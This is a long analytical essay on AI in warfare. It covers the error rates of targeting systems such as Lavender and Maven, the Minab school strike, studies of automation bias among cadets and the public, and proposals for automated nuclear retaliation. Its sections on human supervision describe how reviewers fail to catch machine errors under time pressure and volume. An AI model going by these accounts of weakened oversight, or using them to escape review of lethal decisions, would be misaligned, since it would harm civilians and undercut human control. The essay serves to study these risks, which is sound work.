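Almost no targeting system has a published error rate. Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza, is a partial exception. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of them by hand and judged about 90 per cent of the flags correct, and the army then approved the system for wide use.

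If the 90 per cent figure is right, Lavender is close to the second column of the table, and it would still have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers said that these included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had acquired a phone that a militant once used. The figure also depends on what the checkers accepted as membership of an armed group, since a looser definition would raise it without making civilians any safer.

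Israel's army disputes this whole description of Lavender. It has said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. The two sides disagree as much about how officers used the output as about the software, and outsiders would need the army's records to determine which account is right.

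Even if the 10 per cent error rate were agreed, it would not show whether Lavender made more mistakes than people, because nobody has published an error rate for the lists Israeli analysts used to draw up by hand. The figure also covers only the people the system marked, not those who died because they were in the same building. The number of those deaths depended on how many such deaths commanders were willing to accept, which is a value judgement and not a matter of the software's accuracy.

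### Drones in Ukraine

The most encouraging numbers for automation come from Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that automatic guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That would reduce the number of drones needed for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than two. Drones that lose their signal can hit bystanders when they crash, so the improvement probably spares some bystanders and also saves money.

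In most of these drones, however, a pilot has already picked the target, and the software only keeps the drone locked on to it for the last stretch when jamming cuts the radio link. The figures are therefore evidence that machines are good at hitting what a person has chosen. Finding the target is harder. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, says that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate covers missed targets, and he gives no figure for how often the software picks out something it shouldn't.

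The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 apparently chose its own final target. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Ukrainian officials and drone specialists say they think no pilot was involved, because drones of this type carried a small Nvidia computer and had no antenna for remote steering. The computer held images of the terrain for navigation and code that showed which objects the drone was trained to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. However, it also reports that the published photographs show wreckage from other drones, not from this one.

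If that account is right, the deaths came from a navigation failure. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reported that the drone could not get around a building near the petrol station and exploded there. There is no sign that it mistook a person for a soldier. The Russian operators had chosen the station, which was in a city, and people had trained the drone to look for propane tanks like the ones there. A drone with better software would have carried out the operators' choice more exactly by flying into the tanks, and the explosion might have killed more people.

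Fewer technical errors mean fewer civilian deaths only if the people giving the orders are trying to spare civilians. Arkin's argument assumes an army that wants to obey the law of war but sometimes fails because its soldiers are tired, scared or furious. It has little relevance when the orders themselves violate that law.

### Maven before Iran

In its first years Maven, the American system for finding targets, mainly applied image recognition to drone video. One early case became public only in 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the night in 2019 when American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the arm of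 a third, Barakat. Barakat says the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

The software detected things that people overlook, as its designers intended. If Barakat is telling the truth, detecting more vehicles only gave the commander one more chance to misjudge who was inside. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

In at least one direct comparison, people did better than Maven. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Military Times still gave a figure of roughly 60 per cent for Maven in March 2026. That figure is old for this technology, and current models may well do better. It also covers objects, not people, and does not show how often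 Maven reported a tank where there was none.

### The school at Minab

By 2026 Maven had grown far beyond its use for analyzing video. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff choose targets, match weapons to them and coordinate attacks. According to Military Times, it also included Anthropic's Claude model, which ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. American forces used the system in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab.

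Published death tolls range from more than 150 to nearly 200, though the number of children has varied much less. NPR's early figure, carried by The Public's Radio (2026), was at least 165. Military Times gave at least 168, more than 100 of them under the age of 12, and Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 had died, according to a March statement from Human Rights Watch (2026). Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead in June, including an estimated 120 children, and more than 150 in September, including at least 123 children. An April article from Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that Iran's internet shutdown had made independent checks difficult.

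The mistake began long before the war. The school building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show a wall separating it from the base by about 2016, and painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. The school also had its own website. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Staff looked at the building several more times in the following years without correcting the entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), the first of the two Bloomberg investigations. The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes by hand, and its replacement is years late.

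The second investigation, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), describes the next stage, based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time to finalise targets. In earlier wars, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, which includes checking how each one serves the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of this work in several minutes. The school, still labelled as a Guard facility, went into the system with the other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

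Some of the staff expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why they expected this. Palantir's answer is that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both things could be true at once. The software may have worked as the contract required while its users believed that it was doing a check which nobody had built. (Why people trust machines in this way is a subject for the next section.)

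People had also removed some safeguards. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command, which ran the attack, went from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was optional, and it might not have caught the error. Target vetting, a separate step in which officials look at new imagery and at disagreements about what a target is, was also optional. Central Command did vet targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted this one, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

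Former military officials have said that humans, not AI, are to blame for the strike. The false information did come from people, who classified the site and failed to update the entry. But blaming people alone doesn't fully explain why the error survived, because someone might have looked at the 2018 image in the hours that Maven saved. Commanders could have used that time for checking, but they decided to use it for more targets.

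Minab also counts against one of Arkin's reasons for expecting machines to do better, which was that they could combine more sources faster. Maven combined many sources, but this did not help because the entry that mattered was wrong and the analyst's correction was in a tool outside the system. A governor with a firm rule against attacking schools would still have allowed the strike, because its data did not include the school.

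Even so, a program that compared every target with public maps and websites could have flagged this one with little effort, and might have saved the children. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. This is a good argument for using machines to check targets. It is a much weaker argument for letting them decide what to strike, because a checker's false alarm takes only a few minutes of somebody's time, while a mistaken strike can kill people.

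Much about AI's part in the strike is still secret. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) emphasises that nothing published so far establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, says that humans made the final decisions about what to hit. But the public does not know how highly Maven ranked the school, whether Claude drafted a justification for hitting it, or how long anyone spent on the file. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it.

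By September the inquiry had been nearly finished for months. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no publication before the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November, according to Newsweek. UN investigators had already found in September that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

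### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would give people and machines the same missions, against the same kinds of target and under the same rules, and count both the civilians harmed and the fighters missed. Missed fighters matter because a weapon that never fired would harm no civilians. The test should also consider how much harm the errors cause. If the school had been the only mistake among the first day's 1,000 targets, the error rate would have been 0.1 per cent, and more than 150 people would still have died.

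The answer also depends on what the machine replaces. Kramer reports that some experts argue future weapons should carry AI, because a system that checks what it is about to hit is safer than a shell that falls on whatever is below. The argument is strong when the alternative is an unguided shell, but it does not show that the same system would be safer than a drone with an attentive pilot.

Somalia comes closest to a natural experiment, because Maven arrived there in the middle of a long air campaign. The civilian deaths that Airwars recorded work out to about 0.4 per strike in the two years before Maven and 0.5 in the two years after, so the rate rose along with the total. Shabibi's analysis for Airwars found no evidence that AI had reduced the harm. But the number of American strikes that used Maven remains classified, and any given strike in the later period may not have used it. The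 targeting rules also began to loosen before Maven arrived. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017, nine months before the system's arrival, President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted restrictions from the Obama years. The two years before Maven therefore span two sets of rules.

Official counts of civilian casualties can be late and low. In the first half of 2019, the US command for Africa logged seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, according to internal documents reported by The Intercept (2020). When that article appeared in February 2020, the command acknowledged no civilian casualties in Somalia for 2019. Two months later it admitted that a strike in February 2019 had killed two civilians and injured three. If a military's counts are this late and this low both before and after it adopts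 a new system, it is hard to tell from them whether the system helped.

Journalists and monitoring groups fill some of the gap, but they are more likely to learn of wrongful strikes than of mistakes avoided. A wrongful strike leaves bodies and witnesses, but if software makes an officer notice a child and call off an attack, nobody outside the headquarters hears about it. The public record is therefore probably missing some successes of both machines and people.

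Showing that errors are rare also takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a system wrongly flags fewer than one civilian in 1,000, testers must show it about 3,000 known civilians and see no wrongful flags. They would have to repeat the test after major software updates and when the enemy adapts. For example, fighters who learn that frequent changes of address raise a person's score will stay where they are, while families fleeing the bombing will keep moving and get higher scores.

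An army could do much of this work without combat. It could collect old target files whose accuracy is now known, mix sound ones with faulty ones, and assign them at random to analysts working alone, analysts with software, and software alone. The results would show which group caught the most errors and how many genuine targets each wrongly rejected. No army appears to have published such a test. The Pentagon could start with the Minab file, which includes seven-year-old imagery and the analyst's note from 2019.

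## How well people supervise automated systems

Most proposals for guarding against machine error keep a person in charge. This prevents errors only if the person notices that the machine is wrong and is willing and able to stop it. Psychologists were already testing this with flight crews in the early 1990s, and researchers have recently tested it with future army officers.

### Too much trust and too little

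Automation bias means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, and an error of commission by following the machine when it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault of rejecting a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement, despite evidence that the machine performs better.

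Whether someone trusts a machine too much depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose software and an officer each sort vehicles into two classes, the software is right 95 per cent of the time and the officer 85 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 18.5 per cent of cases, and the software will be right in about 77 per cent of those. If the officer always overrode the software when they disagreed, accuracy would fall to 85 per cent. If the officer always deferred, it would stay at 95 per cent. To improve on that, the officer has to override the software mainly when it is wrong, which usually takes information the software lacks.

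The Vincennes shootdown is well documented, but sources disagree about which kind of bias it shows. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat it as bias against the machine, because the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, treat it as automation bias, on the grounds that the computer labelled the airliner a fighter and nobody in the command crew disagreed. The navy's findings fit the first account better, though the crew misread its displays, which is not quite the same as rejecting the computer's advice.

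### Why people defer

French and Lindsay describe a flight-simulator experiment from the late 1990s by Linda Skitka and colleagues. Participants without a computer aid noticed 97 per cent of the problems. Those with an aid noticed only 59 per cent of the same problems when the aid failed to announce them, even though the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and the other instruments could not. In a small NASA study in 1992, crews made errors of commission, meaning that they acted on wrong advice. An electronic checklist suggested shutting down one engine while the instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three quarters of the crews using that checklist shut down the engine it named, compared with a quarter of those using paper. The crews with the electronic checklist also discussed less information before acting.

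People can become worse at supervising a machine when it is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors when supervising a consistently accurate aid than one whose accuracy varied. Attention fades when there is seldom anything to catch. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, an American general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, gave a discouraging answer. He concludes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are very poor at two things a supervisor needs to do, staying vigilant for long periods and keeping track of the wider situation. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, blames part of the problem on engineers who automate everything they can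 and leave the crew to watch. An opinion article in Military Times, *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), says that skills also fade with disuse.

Time pressure makes checking even harder, and safeguards that cause delays can make the weapon unusable. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission.

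Disagreeing with a machine can also be risky. A Patriot operator who stopped a launch against a real missile might have died along with the rest of the crew. Yet an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who failed to abort the second shot. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had acted as they were trained. Outside the military, the British Post Office believed its faulty accounting software over the people running its branches, and 736 of them were wrongfully prosecuted.

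Designers influence the result by choosing what happens if the operator does nothing. For example, the Patriot missile system needs the operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

Working with a machine may also make people's judgment less independent, and therefore less useful as a check on it. In one experiment reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it stopped helping them.

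### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from a few features whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some features were partly or wholly hidden. In most of these rounds, they received advice after answering and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

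Respondents switched their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. That understates the adviser's influence, because with only two possible answers, random advice contradicts the respondent only about half the time. If nearly everyone kept their answer when the adviser agreed, respondents switched in about 46 per cent of the rounds when it disagreed.

The main finding is that people with a moderate amount of experience with AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured experience with an index that combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They explain this by the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People who got every practice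 round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Harder rounds raised switching by three or four percentage points.

Half the advice was right, so switching was not necessarily a mistake, and the fall to 16 per cent could mean better judgement or stubbornness. An appendix offers better evidence. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. But that background may not explain the rise, because people who know a lot about AI probably also differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

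### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers correct | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| AI was wrong and the person switched to its answer (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
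| AI was right and the person did not switch (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. They switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, and they treated human and AI advisers about the same. The young members of the public responded to neither description. The cadets were more positive about AI's benefits but much less likely to think it more accurate than people.

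That seems sensible, but the advice was random in every condition, so the description of the testing carried no real information. An exaggerated test report would most mislead the cadets who trust well-tested systems.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, but their figures for it, 44 and 45 per cent, are probably too high. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, about 44 per cent of them with AI advice, which would give roughly 519 rounds with advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed was counted as rejecting good advice. The researchers also warn that the measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's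 first answer.

The study also does not show that military training produced the cadets' advantage. The cadets were better at the task, and the public's practice score of 52 per cent was close to guessing. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. However, the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and people's experience of AI changed a great deal in between. The cadets were also volunteers, a little under half of those invited.

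A twelve-minute survey leaves out much of what makes supervision hard in war. Respondents were not in danger or at the end of a long shift, no commander was waiting for their answers, and their mistakes killed no one. They gave an answer before seeing any advice, while an officer with a target list sees the machine's answer first. Respondents also had no time to get used to a machine that is nearly always right. The test could not detect errors of omission, because it gave people no chance to act when the machine gave no advice. In the easier rounds, the picture contained everything respondents needed to check the AI, whereas the analyst's note about the school at Minab was in a separate computer system.

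### When people cannot check

People defer much more when they have nothing to check the advice against. In Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they decided whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, participants in the first experiment (135 people) reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second experiment (423 people), they reversed it 67 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

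"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word. The participants did not know that the robot was guessing, were only about 55 per cent confident in their own answers, and never found out who had been right, so it is understandable that they gave way to an adviser that might have known better. The researchers also say that the task did not resemble real military procedure. But an officer who sees a risk score without the evidence behind it is in much the same position as the participants were.

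Advice can also shift moral choices. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answers. When those 30 received the opposite advice, 28 changed again. The robot and the human had almost the same effect. This is not automation bias, because there was no correct answer, and some cadets might have changed their minds without any advice. The finding still matters for supervision because one program can give the same advice to every officer in an army.

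Experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias. A review of earlier research, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four of the others used experts on tasks that suited them. The studies that did find bias among experts doing realistic work had much weaker evidence. However, Patriot crews were also doing their own work, and their training had taught them to trust the system.

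### The arithmetic of review

Even an alert expert needs time to review each suggestion. An officer who works 220 eight-hour days a year and reviews 50 suggested targets in that time has about 35 hours for each. If software raises the number to 100 suggestions a day, the officer has 4.8 minutes for each, with no breaks, and someone else has to cover the officer's days off.

A hundred suggestions a day comes to 36,500 a year, 730 times as many as before. If 10 per cent are wrong in both periods, the number of wrong suggestions rises from 5 to 3,650. An officer who used to catch four of the five, or 80 per cent, let one through. To let only one through now, the reviewers would have to catch 3,649 of 3,650, or 99.97 per cent. If they still caught 80 per cent, 730 wrong suggestions would get through a year, or two a day.

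If reviewers used to catch a share c of the errors and the number of errors grows k times, they must catch a share of 1 − (1 − c)/k to keep the number of missed errors constant. Even if better software reduced the share of wrong suggestions to 1 per cent, there would be 365 errors a year, and the reviewers would still need to catch 99.7 per cent of them.

An army could restore the old 35 hours per target by employing 730 reviewers, but these systems appeal partly because they need fewer staff. The cadet study cites an American unit in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as the more than 2,000 people in a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war.

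Reviewers could instead spend their time on the doubtful cases. But if the software selects those cases by its own confidence, its most confident errors will get the least attention. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. That might well reduce automation bias, but 4.8 minutes is too short for anyone to form an independent view of a complicated target.

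### Judgement in the design

In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, management professor Michael Santoro calls last-minute override "structurally fragile" and argues that people should exercise their judgement mainly while designing the system.

In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers or a drone then spot one. They can look at its route, its timing and how close it is to known threats. He argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the soldier is instead relying on a hunch formed under stress, the hunch is a poor safeguard. Either way, somebody has to decide how many real threats to miss in order to spare innocent drivers. Santoro thinks doctrine, law and accountable leaders should settle this beforehand, so that the answer does not depend on which soldier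 is on duty. People would still monitor the system, but for signs of general failure, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, instead of reviewing each shot.

Some automated systems already work well without human intervention. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The comparison with other automated systems is limited, because catapult launches are much alike and no one is trying to deceive the aircraft.

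Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying automated weapons before the Pentagon awards a contract. Certification would reveal design choices and give the military and Congress shared evidence about where a system is likely to fail. It would also give reviewers time they otherwise lack.

Santoro states his case for operators who know nothing that the system doesn't, and it is strongest there. But a soldier may have just heard from an informant that the van belongs to a baker. Forbidding an override would then waste information that the system lacks. Having more time also helps people supervise a system. Governments that set tuna quotas by formula, for example, have months to decide whether to override a result.

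His monitors would also face some of the old problems. They would have to watch a screen for signs of general failure for long periods with little to do. It may also take weeks to learn who was in the vans, if anyone finds out at all. Staff could do part of this work later by comparing a month's attacks with what investigators found, but the system would already have carried out those attacks.

### Cases the designers did not foresee

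The most serious objection is that designers cannot foresee the cases that matter most. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for fighting the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Accepting a high risk of error made sense there, but Patriot worked in lower, more crowded skies, where friendly aircraft also flew. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning they coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. The false missile track that led to the F/A-18's destruction came from radar interference.

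Automated systems can also surprise their users through ordinary software faults. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A small timing error in the software had grown over about 100 hours of continuous running, far longer than the designers had expected the system to be left on. Ding (2024) concludes from a study of military accidents that the way developers built such systems made their users likely to fail. That supports Santoro's emphasis on design, but it is also a reason to doubt that designers will get it right.

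Santoro replies that if a situation is too strange for a model trained on plenty of data, a single frightened operator is unlikely to do better. This is a fair point if the operator has to identify the strange object. But an operator can also hold fire, and suspecting that something is wrong takes less knowledge than working out what it is. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a false warning of American missiles without knowing what had caused it.

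Engineers could program the same caution into software by making it hold fire whenever its data look unfamiliar. But a dangerous error may involve data that look familiar, as when Patriot's computer misclassified interference as a ballistic missile.

A sensible limit set at the design stage also lasts only as long as commanders respect it. When the army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. After the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the army came to rely on that mode, and by 2002 it had made it the default in official guidance. Certification before purchase could not have prevented this, because the army changed how it used Patriot years after buying it.

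## Would automated decisions make war less likely?

Even if machines made as many mistakes as people, automation could save lives by preventing wars from starting. Its supporters expect this for several reasons. They say that retaliation no one can call off would deter attackers, that machines would stay calm in a crisis, and that better forecasts would stop leaders from starting wars they cannot win. (Disputes over fish, which a fixed formula might also prevent, come in the next section.)

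### Retaliation that no one can call off

Many nuclear threats are hard to believe. Suppose a government threatens to use nuclear weapons if an enemy invades its ally. Once the invasion has begun, carrying out the threat would invite nuclear retaliation, so a sensible leader would probably not do it, and the enemy knows this. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government can make such a threat believable through commitment, which means deliberately giving up the ability to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

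Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that an automated launch system could serve the same purpose, because a computer does not take into account how ruinous using nuclear weapons would be unless someone programs it to.

Automating retaliation would add most to threats that are barely credible now, and those mostly concern something less than national survival. Suppose an attacker would gain G if the victim did nothing and lose L if the victim retaliated. On average, the attacker gains only if the chance of retaliation is below G/(G + L). If L is 99 times G, the attacker should expect to lose once that chance exceeds 1 per cent. Anyone thinking of destroying a country with missiles hidden at sea already faces a far higher chance than that, so making retaliation certain would add little deterrence.

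The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, came closest to automatic nuclear retaliation. Once the leadership had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one and its link to the leadership had failed, it passed the authority to launch to a junior officer in a protected bunker. This officer still had to make the final decision (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*), so Perimeter delegated the decision more to a person than to a machine.

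A retaliatory system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter could plausibly make leaders more patient, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed doesn't have to launch at the first warning. Perimeter also waited for actual explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a satellite signal. But the Soviet government never announced the system, and a commitment can't deter adversaries who don't know about it. Even a government that publicized such a system would struggle to prove what its software would do. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green compare this to tearing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken without being able to throw it out of the window, because the country loses flexibility without gaining deterrence.

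### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, called for the United States to consider a system that would go further than Perimeter. The president would approve a set of responses in advance, and artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, choose the appropriate response and order it. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine's missile about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six. Lowther and McGiffin feared that this would be too little time for a president to understand an attack, decide what to do and transmit orders.

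They also considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or place missiles close enough to its adversaries that they felt equally exposed and agreed to arms control. They admitted that artificial intelligence often fails, and that nobody can practise nuclear war repeatedly, as a program does when it learns the board game Go. Their main concern was the shrinking time to respond to an attack, and they did not insist on automation as the remedy.

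O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the time a president has to respond to an attack had hardly shrunk. Russia's new Avangard glider is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long route, which gives a president more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could destroy a port but could not reach a command centre as far inland as Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast are a real danger to Washington, but they have been for decades.

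O'Brien also doubted that the software would have accurate information. Before a war, an adversary has good reason to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting starts, it will attack the sensors and the communications that link them. A Go program doesn't have this problem because it always has the exact position of every stone. O'Brien did want automation for sorting intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba, but its analysts did not connect them until the Cuban Missile Crisis was over.

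The submarines are the best reason to reject the proposal. If they would survive a surprise attack, so would the weapons for retaliation, and only the authority to use them might be lost. O'Brien suggests cheaper ways to preserve that authority, including mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and a letter of last resort. Britain already uses such letters, which contain orders for a submarine's captain to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. A letter, like an automated system, relies on a judgement made in advance, but a captain with weeks of food on board has time to find out whether the country has been destroyed.

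Most nuclear powers say they want people to keep control. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write that seven of the nine, including Russia, have said so in some form. But Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia has made no such pledge, so its position is at best vague.

Schwartz and Horowitz also used Russia in their experiments, which asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was making nuclear threats. All three groups gave at least some evidence that an automated threat was more believable, or more effective, than one that left the decision to people. The results were not consistent across the groups, and answering a survey is very different from facing a real ultimatum, but the results broadly fit the arithmetic. Backing down in this scenario means abandoning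 Estonia, and in an article for War on the Rocks, the researchers raise the same possibility for Poland. An automated threat might prevent a war between Russia and NATO, but it would do so by making it safer for Russia to invade a country like Estonia.

### False alarms

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later explained that the system showed only five missiles, and he would have expected a real attack to involve far more.

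Engineers could have written Petrov's reasoning into software as a rule to ignore small attacks, but an enemy that discovered the rule would know how many missiles it could safely send first. Perimeter would not have responded to the false alarm Petrov faced, because its design required a nuclear explosion and none had occurred. The system that Lowther and McGiffin described would have lacked that protection, because it was meant to respond to weapons still in the air.

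One case cannot show how often people catch such errors, and Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning. Nobody knows the real chance that a false alarm would cause a launch, but invented numbers can illustrate how the risk grows over many alarms. Suppose an automated system receives 50 serious false alarms during its life, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a launch. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one launch is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If the chance is 0.01 per cent for each alarm, the overall chance is about 0.5 per cent. If two rival countries each had the less reliable system and received 50 false alarms, the chance of at least one launch between them would be about 63 per cent, and a launch by one country would probably trigger a launch by the other.

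A supporter could fairly answer that the system also prevents deliberate attacks. Suppose it cut the chance of one over the same period from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. It would reduce the total risk only if accidental launches added less than about 4 percentage points, so the chance of a launch could be no more than about 0.08 per cent for each false alarm. This assumes that people would never launch on a false alarm. If they might, the system could launch somewhat more often and still reduce the total risk. To be 95 per cent confident that the system met the 0.08 per cent limit, testers would have to put it through roughly 3,700 realistic false alarms without a single launch. Real false alarms are too rare to provide that many tests, so engineers would have to invent the rest, and they could miss kinds that nobody has anticipated.

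### Are machines calmer?

Leaders have started wars out of revenge, fear and frustration, as Renic (2026) notes in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*. Software has no grievances and no reputation to defend. But fear can also prevent wars. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, suggests that intense fear helped shape how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis. Software that feels no anger might still be reckless because it feels no fear either.

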